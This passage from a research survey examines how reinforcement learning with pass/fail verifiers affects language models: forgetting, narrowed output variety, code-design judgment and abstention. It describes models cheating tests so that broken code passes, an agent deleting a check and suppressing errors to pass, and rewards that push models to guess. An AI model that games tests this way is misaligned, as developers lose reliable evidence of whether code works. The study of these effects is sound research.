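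Cheating follows the same arithmetic as rewriting, but cheats can pass every time. Say 1% of attempts cheat and always pass, while honest attempts pass 40% of the time. Each round of filtering multiplies the odds of cheating by 1/0.4 = 2.5, so after five rounds about half of all attempts are cheats. The measured pass rate has risen from 41% to 70%, while the share of attempts that really fix the bug has fallen from 40% to 20%. If the model could instead learn exactly which outputs pass, as in the KL derivation, cheats would level off at 2.5% of attempts.

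Rewrites at least repair the program, so the developer gives up some readability for more working code. When the model cheats, the code passes the tests without working as it should, so the developer can't see the problem from the test results.

Verifiers that make mistakes pose a related danger. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses RLVR with such a verifier and finds a sharp threshold. Without a KL penalty, training drives the policy towards entirely good or entirely bad outputs, depending on which side of the threshold the verifier falls. Any KL penalty prevents total collapse, but a weak one may still let the policy come very close.

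### Evidence that RLVR changes models little

Some experiments suggest that these worries are exaggerated, because reinforcement learning barely affects a model's existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They used either SFT or GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. They tested the models on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and coding. Because the results depend on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the trained task and on the unrelated benchmarks.

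As the GRPO models improved at the new task, their scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT models reached similar accuracy on the new task, but their scores on the old benchmarks fell a lot, most of all after training on mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same pattern when it learned to pick up a can. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared how the language models internally represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means no change from the original model, the GRPO model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56.

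They argue that forgetting depends on how far the policy moves from the original model, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% with language models. RLVR moves the policy less because it trains on outputs that the model already produces. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did. Training on outside examples, including wrong ones the model was trained to avoid, did about as badly as SFT.

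The image experiment also shows that SFT doesn't always cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. The network had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct. When Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on labels they had calculated to be as close as possible to the network's existing predictions, the network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. The SFT examples for the mathematics and chemistry tasks came from other models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a model would forget when trained on examples written by people.

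Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward converges to the nearest policy that always passes. In the bug-fixing example, this is the policy with 31% rewrites. The proof assumes that the set of policies the model can represent has a convenient shape, which they acknowledge is generally not true for neural networks. If styles move as blocks, the model may not be able to reach the 31% policy.

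### Replications and exceptions in 2026

Later work mostly agrees that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites several comparisons with this result, including controlled experiments in which the difference was attributed to training on the model's own outputs. In a small run described in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a score on school mathematics from 44.8% to 47.2% with average forgetting of only 0.2 points, but one would expect little forgetting with such a modest gain.

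The size of the gap seems to depend on the examples. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that SFT on outputs from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, whose own outputs were presumably closer to the training examples. On one difficult science benchmark outside the training domain, the Qwen model trained with SFT even scored higher than the ones trained with reinforcement learning.

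The proposed law connecting KL divergence to forgetting has held up less well. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, although each correlation was based on only six data points. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* used a different measure of drift and found that two training runs with almost the same drift retained 83% and 95% of the model's earlier performance.

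There are also cases where reinforcement learning forgets a lot. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five recent tasks in a row, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. They measured accuracy on each task just after the model had learned it and again at the end:

| Method | Just after learning | At the end | Loss |
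|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 points |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 points |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 points |

GRPO still lost less than half as much as SFT, so the result contradicts the claim that reinforcement learning hardly forgets, but not the claim that it forgets less than SFT. Adding the usual KL penalty didn't reliably help across model sizes. Luo and colleagues point out that developers compute the penalty on the current task, while the forgetting happens on earlier ones. Likewise, a penalty computed on bug fixes doesn't directly limit how the model's letters to customers change.

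Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found forgetting even when the set of tasks stayed fixed. They collected the successful attempts from GRPO runs and used them for SFT on fresh copies of the starting model, either in their original order or shuffled. Since the examples were the same, any difference had to come from the order. For a Llama model learning to code, final accuracy on each problem was on average 12.4 points below its peak with the original order and 4.3 points below with the shuffled order. With 64 tries per problem, the original-order model solved 71.2% of the problems and the shuffled model 77.6%. Original-order models solved fewer problems in 64 tries in five of six settings.

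Shenfeld and colleagues credit training on a model's own latest outputs with preserving old abilities, but this training can also narrow the range of solutions the model finds. Shen and colleagues could reduce this narrowing by mixing earlier successes back into the training.

None of these experiments measured patch size, tone or other qualities the check omits, and a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that they stay the same. If the share of rewrites rises fourfold, from 20% to just over 82%, and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is about 0.9 for the whole output, or less than 0.005 per token in a 200-token patch. At β = 0.001, the penalty for this shift is 0.0009, while the pass rate rises by 0.25.

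## Style: the form and variety of outputs

Researchers can study style by looking at how correct answers to the same question differ. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of counting the divisors of 196. One solution factorises 196 as 2² × 7² and multiplies (2 + 1) by (2 + 1). Another lists the pairs 1 × 196, 2 × 98, 4 × 49, 7 × 28 and 14 × 14 and counts the different numbers. Both reach nine, so a verifier that compares final answers passes both.

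A reader can judge the form of a solution from that solution alone, but needs a set of outputs to judge variety. If a model solves a problem by factorising in all 100 of its attempts, its method never varies, though nothing is wrong with any single attempt. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sampled 20,000 stories from four current models using five prompts, and found that 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "clockmaker", occur in 88.3% of them. Someone who asked for only one story would have no reason to object to a clockmaker in it. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that larger models and more post-training make each story more like individual human stories, but that the stories as a set lack the variety of human ones.

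Form and variety therefore need separate evidence. For form, one experiment in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with RLVR and then tested it on open-ended requests. Its score on one benchmark rose from 20.8 to about 23, and its score on another went from 26.0 to between 25 and 27. Training on chat requests with a learned reward model raised the scores to 35.1 and 45.9. On this evidence, RLVR neither damages the general quality of a model's chat answers nor improves it much. Researchers have found larger losses in variety.

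### Four versions of one model finish the same stories

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows Olmo, an openly documented 32-billion-parameter model, through four successive versions. The base version had learned only to predict text. The developers then applied SFT, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO) and RLVR. DPO takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

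Li and colleagues cut off human stories after 40, 60, 80 or 90% of their sentences and had each model version write five endings. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 that recruited writers wrote in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They compared the generated endings with the original human ones.

The first of three measures was thematic motion. A program turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the distance between neighbouring sentences' embeddings showed how far the story had jumped. The standard deviation of the jumps divided by their mean shows how uneven they are. This ratio is 0.117/1.133, or about 0.10, for human endings to *New Yorker* stories and 0.095/1.167, or about 0.08, for the RLVR version. The model's jumps were slightly longer but more alike, whereas people tend to stay with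 a subject and then leave it abruptly. Shuffling the sentences lowered the human ratio by 0.023 and the model's by 0.005, so most of the gap comes from the order in which people put their sentences.

To measure emotion, Li and colleagues labelled every sentence with a classifier and counted those expressing conflict (such as anger or disgust), those expressing surprise or curiosity, and neutral ones. The classifier was right on only 66% of test sentences, but they calculated that such errors would make people and models look more alike, so the true gaps are probably larger.

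The last measure was linguistic style. It used a second kind of embedding, which represents how a sentence is written regardless of its subject. Li and colleagues averaged this embedding over each ending and measured how much the averages varied from story to story.

There was one complication. The base version saw only the opening of the story, while the later versions also got an instruction to keep its tone, style and voice. As a control, Li and colleagues gave the base version the same instruction. These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

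| Who wrote the endings | Unevenness of jumps | Conflict, surprise or curiosity | Neutral | Spread of style (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.101 | 41.0% | 28.7% | 1.00 |
| Base, opening only | 0.093 | 79.0% | 13.3% | 3.02 |
| Base, with instruction | 0.100 | 68.9% | 18.8% | 0.70 |
| After SFT | 0.086 | 36.5% | 35.0% | 0.52 |
| After DPO | 0.079 | 22.0% | 43.1% | 0.34 |
| After RLVR | 0.079 | 20.7% | 45.1% | 0.37 |

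The instruction alone cut the spread of style from 3.02 to 0.70, so most of the apparent loss between the base version and SFT came from the prompt. But the instruction didn't make the jumps more even. With it, the base version was about as uneven as people, and the whole decline in unevenness came from SFT and DPO. In the main analysis, which used all the stories, unevenness was 8.0% below the human level for the base version, 15.1% below after SFT, and 22.2% below after both DPO and RLVR.

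Comparing one model with a magazine's many authors is also a little unfair, since any single author varies less than a group. Li and colleagues therefore compared the five endings that each version wrote for the same opening. The variance among them was 0.83 times the base version's after SFT, 0.37 times after DPO and 0.43 times after RLVR. The effect of SFT is unclear, because the average distance between two endings rose to 1.14 times the base level, and because the base version had a different prompt and wrote shorter endings. The fall from SFT to DPO has neither problem. By this measure, most of the narrowing happened during DPO, and RLVR reversed a little of it.

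### Which stage to blame

DPO is a more likely cause of the flat writing in Olmo's stories than RLVR, even though RLVR's verifier ignores style. Hamilton and Mimno also point to preference data. The 11 words they study are uncommon in published literature and in pretraining data, but they occur in preference data that all four models were probably trained on.

The small recovery after RLVR isn't strong evidence about verifiers either. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, describes a reinforcement learning stage that mixes checkable tasks with general chat scored by a language model. RLVR also came last, when outputs were already less varied.

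Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the stage responsible changes with the training data. They studied 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories. For each prompt they drew 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. This table gives the variety left after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's:

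| Version of Olmo 3 | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety in SFT, which used about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from Think's SFT version and trained on examples from a wider range of models, which brought its variety back up from 38% to 62%. So SFT can increase the variety of a model's outputs as well as reduce it. Since these examples came from models, the results don't show how much variety a model would keep if it learned from the work of many people.

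RL-Zero, which skipped SFT and DPO, kept 93% of the base model's variety, but this is weak evidence that RLVR preserves variety, because the RL-Zero models had hardly improved. They solved only 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The loss could be large when reinforcement learning started from a more capable model. On the same problems, Instruct's reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's variety.

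### RLVR on its own

Experiments that change only the RLVR stage give more direct evidence. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared each of two models, both already trained on another model's solutions, before and after RLVR. They gave both versions the same 200 partial solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and had each version continue every partial solution 128 times. Another language model then grouped the continuations that made the same mathematical step.

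After RLVR, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model produced an average of 2.25 fewer distinct steps per partial solution, and the share of its continuations in the largest group rose by 3.3 percentage points. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model produced 7.97 fewer, and its share in the largest group rose by 7.0 points. Some of the missing steps may have been mistakes.

A second test deals with that problem. Saha and colleagues took pairs of continuations from solutions that had reached the right answer and used entropy to measure how evenly each model's preference was split between the two. Entropy is about 0.69 for an even split and 0 when the model always prefers one continuation. RLVR lowered entropy for more than 95% of pairs, but only by 0.006 on average for Qwen and 0.023 for Gemma. Starting from an even split, those drops would produce splits of about 56 to 44 for Qwen and 61 to 39 for Gemma.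 The measure averages over tokens, so the gap between the probabilities of two whole continuations can be larger.

They also compared pairs that expressed the same step in different words. In three of the four models in this test, preferences narrowed more between different steps than between different wordings of the same step. RLVR therefore narrowed the choice of method as well as the phrasing.

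A model can get better at a task while its outputs become less varied. When Saha and colleagues trained a Qwen model to solve mazes, it solved 7.6% of 500 test mazes before RLVR and 13.0% after. But when a program blocked every move into a wall, the earlier version solved 62.6% and the RLVR version only 39.2%. The earlier version tried more routes, which helped once it could no longer hit a wall. RLVR also raised the average probability of turning back at a dead end from 0.7% to 15.4%, so the model recovered better from wrong turns even though it explored less.

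Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* that a model's solutions to its training problems grew steadily more alike in wording, logic and meaning during RLVR. They applied RLVR directly to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, so no earlier post-training stage could have caused this convergence. They ran 200 steps of GRPO or DAPO without a KL penalty and sampled 32 solutions to each of 300 training problems. Most problems ended up with two to four recurring solution structures. About 45% of the training problems had no more than two, compared with 22% of problems the model hadn't trained on.

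Zhang and colleagues used this convergence to guess which problems had been in a model's training data. Given one problem from the training data and one from outside it, their detector picked the training problem 70% of the time on average across eight models, compared with 50% by chance. The detector's scores for the two groups therefore differed but overlapped a lot. The study didn't separate correct solutions from wrong ones, so part of the convergence may come from the model making fewer errors.

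The detector also scored 76% on a model that had learned by SFT from an RLVR model's solutions. Memorisation during SFT might explain this, or the student may have copied its teacher's narrow range of outputs. DeepSeek-R1, one of the teachers for Olmo's Think version, had gone through RLVR, so that training could account for some of the variety Think lost in SFT.

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao et al., 2025) trained models from scratch on known data and found that reinforcement learning for mathematics consistently settled on one dominant kind of output, amplifying patterns from pretraining. Models of different sizes settled on different kinds of output, even with the same data. This fits the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that training on one correct solution mainly promotes others that use the same method.

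The second premise therefore holds for variety of method in mathematics, though the measured effects are often small. For stories, the evidence points mainly to preference data and model-written examples. Saha and colleagues note that their comparison doesn't separate the verifier's effect from that of training on a model's own attempts.

### When narrowing is a gain

If a question has one right answer, varying the answer only adds errors. Jain and colleagues contrast "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" with "Name one Spanish-speaking country", which has many right answers. When the task is to find the divisors of 196, only the method should vary, while almost everything about a riddle can vary.

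Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost variety was error by repeating their measurement on correct outputs only. The share of the loss that remained, and so was real narrowing, depended on the task:

- 83% when following checkable instructions about format
- 57% to 64% in mathematics
- 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another

Real narrowing matters to someone who samples many solutions to a mathematics question and takes the most common answer, because repeating one method tends to repeat its mistakes. It may not matter to someone who asks once and gets a correct solution. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised accuracy by 15 points for the model with twice as much variety among its correct solutions, and by 7 points for the other. On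 questions designed around popular misconceptions, taking the most common answer lowered every model's accuracy, because that answer was often the misconception.

Sometimes people want every output to have the same form. A company may want all its letters to customers to sound alike, and a reviewer is happy if every bug fix is small. Uniformity is unwanted on contested questions, because a model with little variety that answers millions of people may give all of them the same view. On prompts about values and controversial topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety.

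Embedding measures of variety count some differences that readers wouldn't care about. Jain and colleagues asked people whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different. A general embedding measure had a correlation of 0.78 with the majority's verdicts, while language models given instructions on which differences mattered for each kind of task reached 0.90 to 0.94.

### Whether human writing should be the standard

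In fiction, individual stories can improve while the stories as a group become less varied. When Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare stories, it chose those from Think and Instruct over the base model's more than 97% of the time, although they were 63% less varied. But GPT-4.1-mini may favor the same qualities as other models, and the comparison included no human stories. Li and colleagues didn't ask readers about quality, so they make no claim about it.

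When human stories are the standard, it matters which humans wrote them. The RLVR version fell about 20 percentage points short of *New Yorker* authors in its share of sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity, but only about 6 points short of StoryStar authors. A model that matched StoryStar perfectly would also reproduce its clichés. Training a discriminator to tell human outputs from the policy's would require the same choice of corpus.

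Li and colleagues consider the objection that post-training only does what a good editor does, cutting excess emotion and smoothing out erratic writing. They reply that the RLVR version overshoots the human level and ends up further from it than the base version was. Their figures support this for neutral sentences, where the base version was 15 points below people and the RLVR version 16 points above, but not for conflict, where the base version was 27 points above and the RLVR version 12 points below. Their stronger reply is that professional editors worked on the *New Yorker* stories, which have the most conflict and surprise of the three collections, so editing doesn't have to make fiction neutral.

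It is fairer to judge the model by its instruction to keep each story's tone, style and voice. On a measure of stylistic distance, human endings from different collections were up to 0.61 apart, while the RLVR version's endings were at most 0.01 apart. Whether or not a reader likes *The New Yorker*, the RLVR version failed to follow the instruction, because it wrote in nearly the same style whichever collection the opening came from.

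## Judgment: decisions that no test settles

Deciding where a change belongs in a codebase takes judgment, as does deciding when to say "I don't know", and researchers have studied both decisions in language models.

Suppose the shop's sales record is sometimes missing a day. A programmer could make `total_sales` skip that day, or make the code that loads the record fill the gap with a zero. Both changes give the same total, so a test of the total passes either way. But the zero also reaches every other function that reads the record, including any that averages sales over the days the shop was open.

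*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of the other decision. An owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give the dog. The amount depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned, so a good reply would be to ask for it.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Contributors to open-source software propose changes as pull requests, and a project's maintainers decide whether to merge them into the main code. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that had passed automatic tests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real issues from open-source Python projects and a program grades the fixes by running tests.

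METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests that five models had written for 95 tasks, along with 47 of the original human patches, and were not told whether a person or a model had written each one. The projects had merged all 47 human patches, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

METR used that 68% as the baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, compared with 34.9 points lower without the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

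Poor judgment explains only part of the gap. The maintainers rejected some patches mainly because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and better tests could catch those faults. They rejected others that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. The main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which doesn't fit well with the idea that each new model writes worse code because developers train it harder on tests.

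The human baseline also shows how much maintainers disagree. They rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted, although on average they rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable. Some of the rejections may be due to the age of the issues and the lack of the projects' usual automatic checks. Still, a reward based on one maintainer's verdict would be noisy.

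In METR's study, each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the figures may not hold for models from late 2026.

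### A check in the wrong method

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) tested somewhat later models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3-Codex, as agents that read files, ran commands and edited code by themselves. It describes three patches that were designed worse than the human versions.

One patch was for Apache Dubbo, a framework that lets programs call each other over a network. Dubbo passes each parameter of a call along a chain of components called resolvers. A resolver's `accept()` method determines whether it handles the parameter, and its `resolveValue()` method supplies the value. The task was to stop the last resolver from decoding stream parameters, since Dubbo supplies the stream itself later. The human patch put the check in `resolveValue()`, so the resolver still accepted the parameter but didn't decode it. The agent put the same check in `accept()`, so the last resolver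 rejected the parameter, and three tests that used to pass failed.

The tests caught that mistake, but they missed two others in nushell, a command-line shell. In one task, nushell had to report an error when someone used `break` or `continue` outside a loop. The human patch added a check and exempted one known false alarm. The agent deleted the function needed for the check and suppressed the error in every block of code. Its patch passed only because a fallback elsewhere happened to catch the error. The agent had broken a written requirement, so a better test could have caught this mistake too.

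The remaining case depends more on judgment. The human and the agent both extended nushell's type checker, and both patches passed all the new tests. When types didn't match, the human's patch recorded the expected type as structured data that other code could inspect, while the agent's patch recorded it as plain text. The agent also left 35 lines of duplicate logic in place. It changed two files and the human changed seven, so a reward for small patches would probably have favored the worse design.

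Deng and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such mistakes are. Their main experiment gives some idea of how much early mistakes affect later work. Models scored over 80% when they started each task from a clean copy of the project, but no more than 38% when they had to build on their own earlier code. The score goes up when new features work and down when old ones break, so later tasks can expose a bad decision that passed the tests for its own task. But a model that reviewed the failures attributed about 57% of them to plain logic errors, so the drop doesn't measure judgment alone.

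### What happens to agents' code after a merge

Studies of code that maintainers really did merge are more favorable to the agents. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed pull requests from five commercial agents for 90 days after they were merged, along with human ones from many of the same projects. The table gives the share that someone later reverted (undid), and the share merged in the first place, calculated from Kraishan's counts:

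| Author | Merged | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |

Codex's changes were reverted about half as often as people's, and Devin's were reverted somewhat more often than people's. The revert rates for the other three agents didn't differ significantly from people's. None of the five agents' changes needed more follow-up work per changed line than people's did.

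These results don't show that the agents have good judgment, because maintainers had already filtered the code. Maintainers merged only 43% of Copilot's pull requests, so the merged code also reflects their judgment. People also choose which tasks to give an agent, and may choose simple ones. Merge rates don't isolate the agents' judgment either, since *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) links unmerged fixes to failing tests, incomplete work, workflow and timing. All the pull requests in Kraishan's study date from before August 2025.

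Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran SonarQube, a program that checks code for problems, before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one problem. Of the 1,190 problems, 89% were "code smells", signs that code will be hard to maintain, such as repeated text strings and overly complex functions. They didn't compare the agents with people, so we can't tell whether people would have done better. Since SonarQube is a program, a developer could add its warnings to the reward.

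Maintainers can also be too generous. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-measured 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the gain, while nine made no significant difference or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code. A model trained to win maintainers' approval could therefore learn to make claims that nobody checks.

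None of these studies of code shows that RLVR caused the bad decisions, so the second premise is still unproven for decisions about code. The studies examine finished products that had been through several kinds of training, and none compares a model before and after RLVR. The agent that put its check in `accept()` may simply never have learned how Dubbo's resolvers fit together.

### Why a pass/fail reward favors guessing

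The case against pass/fail rewards is stronger when it comes to teaching a model to say "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess has a probability p of being right. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing earns p on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero, even if it is only 1%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves more generally that if a grader gives no credit for abstaining and accepts at least one answer, some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is about what the grader will accept.

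GRPO turns this into pressure against abstaining. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, guessing right once, guessing wrong five times and saying "I don't know" twice. The right guess gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven attempts get −0.38 each, so training makes "I don't know" less likely, along with the wrong guesses. A group with no right answers produces no update, so the pressure comes only from questions the model sometimes gets right. The damage depends on whether the habit of guessing spreads to questions it can't answer.

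The habit of giving a definite answer seems to spread beyond the training problems. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with a pass/fail reward, then tested them on problems that have no single answer. One test problem was adapted from a problem in which someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. The test version leaves out "starting from 1", so the erased number could also be 37, if the numbers ran from 27 to 44. A trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

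Refusals fell in all four models. On one set of unanswerable word problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 30% of the time before training and 8% after, even though Song and colleagues had told the model in every question to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for refusing those. The same Qwen model now refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. The algorithm was the same in both runs, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to destroy abstention. The result depends on which behavior is rewarded. However, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%, and the change barely helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose refusal rate rose from 0% to 4%.

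The Qwen model's refusals also rose from 9% to 99% on unanswerable factual questions, which were unlike anything in the new training problems. But the model may have started refusing ordinary factual questions too. The tests with answerable questions covered only mathematics and some physics, so they don't rule this out.

### How much of the loss comes from RLVR

Kirichenko and colleagues provide independent evidence about the RLVR stage. They tested the versions of Tülu 3 that its developers released after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. For most kinds of question, SFT and DPO made the model more likely to abstain when it should, and RLVR then made it less likely. The exception was questions that lacked essential context, like the one about the dog, where abstention fell sharply during SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that this happened because the SFT examples contained too few questions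 of this kind.

Their main result, that reasoning training lowers abstention by 24% on average, is weaker evidence about RLVR because both of the reasoning models tested had learned by SFT on other models' worked reasoning. Compared with the models they were built from, they abstained less. They often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Giving one of them more room to reason improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which got worse on one dataset.

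*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes experiments by Yin and colleagues on requests that a model can't fulfil because it lacks the right software tool. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to invent a tool or misuse an irrelevant one. Switching reasoning on with a prompt, with no extra training, had the same effect, so reasoning at length may contribute to the problem even without RLVR.

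Taken together, the before-and-after comparisons support the second premise for abstention much better than any of the code studies do for design decisions.

### Paying the model to admit doubt

An obvious remedy is to charge for wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence the developer wants the model to have before it answers. Guessing then earns

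p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A developer who wants answers only above 90% confidence would set the penalty at 9. Somebody has to choose t, and the right choice is different for a pub quiz and a dose of prednisone. The formula carries out that decision but doesn't make it.

Penalizing wrong answers can also backfire in training. *KARL* (2026) reports that a plain pass/fail reward raised accuracy on factual questions but eliminated abstention, while a fixed penalty of 1 often led models to abstain on everything. A model that is usually wrong early in training earns more by abstaining, and once it stops answering, it produces no right answers to learn from.

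*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports more success with a reward of 1 for an answer that was either correct or openly uncertain. After training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 55.2% of one set of factual questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

Examples of refusals don't reliably teach a model when to refuse. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) used SFT on a search agent that got 47% of its questions wrong. When refusals made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training examples, the agent refused only 11% to 13% of the time. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 53% to at most 60%. The agent learned to refuse some questions, but it was not very good at choosing which ones.

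### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid the choice of a threshold during training by having the model state its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1 along with each answer. Their reward is

v − (q − v)²

where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

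p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the reward favors calibrated confidence, meaning that the model is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the reward also favors giving the answer most likely to be right. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.09 when it states 30% confidence and −0.40 when it states 100%. The ordinary pass/fail reward would average 0.30 in both cases.

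The exact penalty matters. With the logarithmic score, another common measure of calibration, a model that states 50% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would earn more, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with each reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked information. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence:

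| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass/fail reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Pass/fail training worsened calibration on the other datasets but improved it on HotpotQA. The error shrank there because the model gave more right answers, and its stated confidence seems to have gone up as well. The model was still wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions, and its calibration error was 0.37, the same as if it had reported 100% confidence in every answer.

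The confidence reward removed nearly all of the error on HotpotQA and about half of it elsewhere, with almost no loss of accuracy. When Damani and colleagues instead prompted the pass/fail model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, the error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 elsewhere.

They also started with examples in a separate experiment on mathematics. SFT on 500 analyses of uncertainty, written by DeepSeek-R1, gave the best calibration on other subjects, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. *RL-ARC* (2026) reports that training directly for calibration often lowers accuracy too, and presents a method that reduces this drop by also using the model's confidence in its reasoning.

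Part of judgment can therefore be checked without demonstrations. This works here because the verifier already has the right answer and can compare it with the stated confidence without extra work. Song and colleagues could reward refusals because they knew which problems had missing information. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also trains a model to name the missing fact or ask for it after refusing, which is what the dog's owner needed. But there is no answer key for whether Dubbo's check belongs in `accept()` or `resolveValue()`. A developer could judge the choice by later tests, as *SWE-Milestone* does, or by asking maintainers, who disagreed with their own projects about a third of the time.

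## Norms of good practice: showing the work and respecting the task

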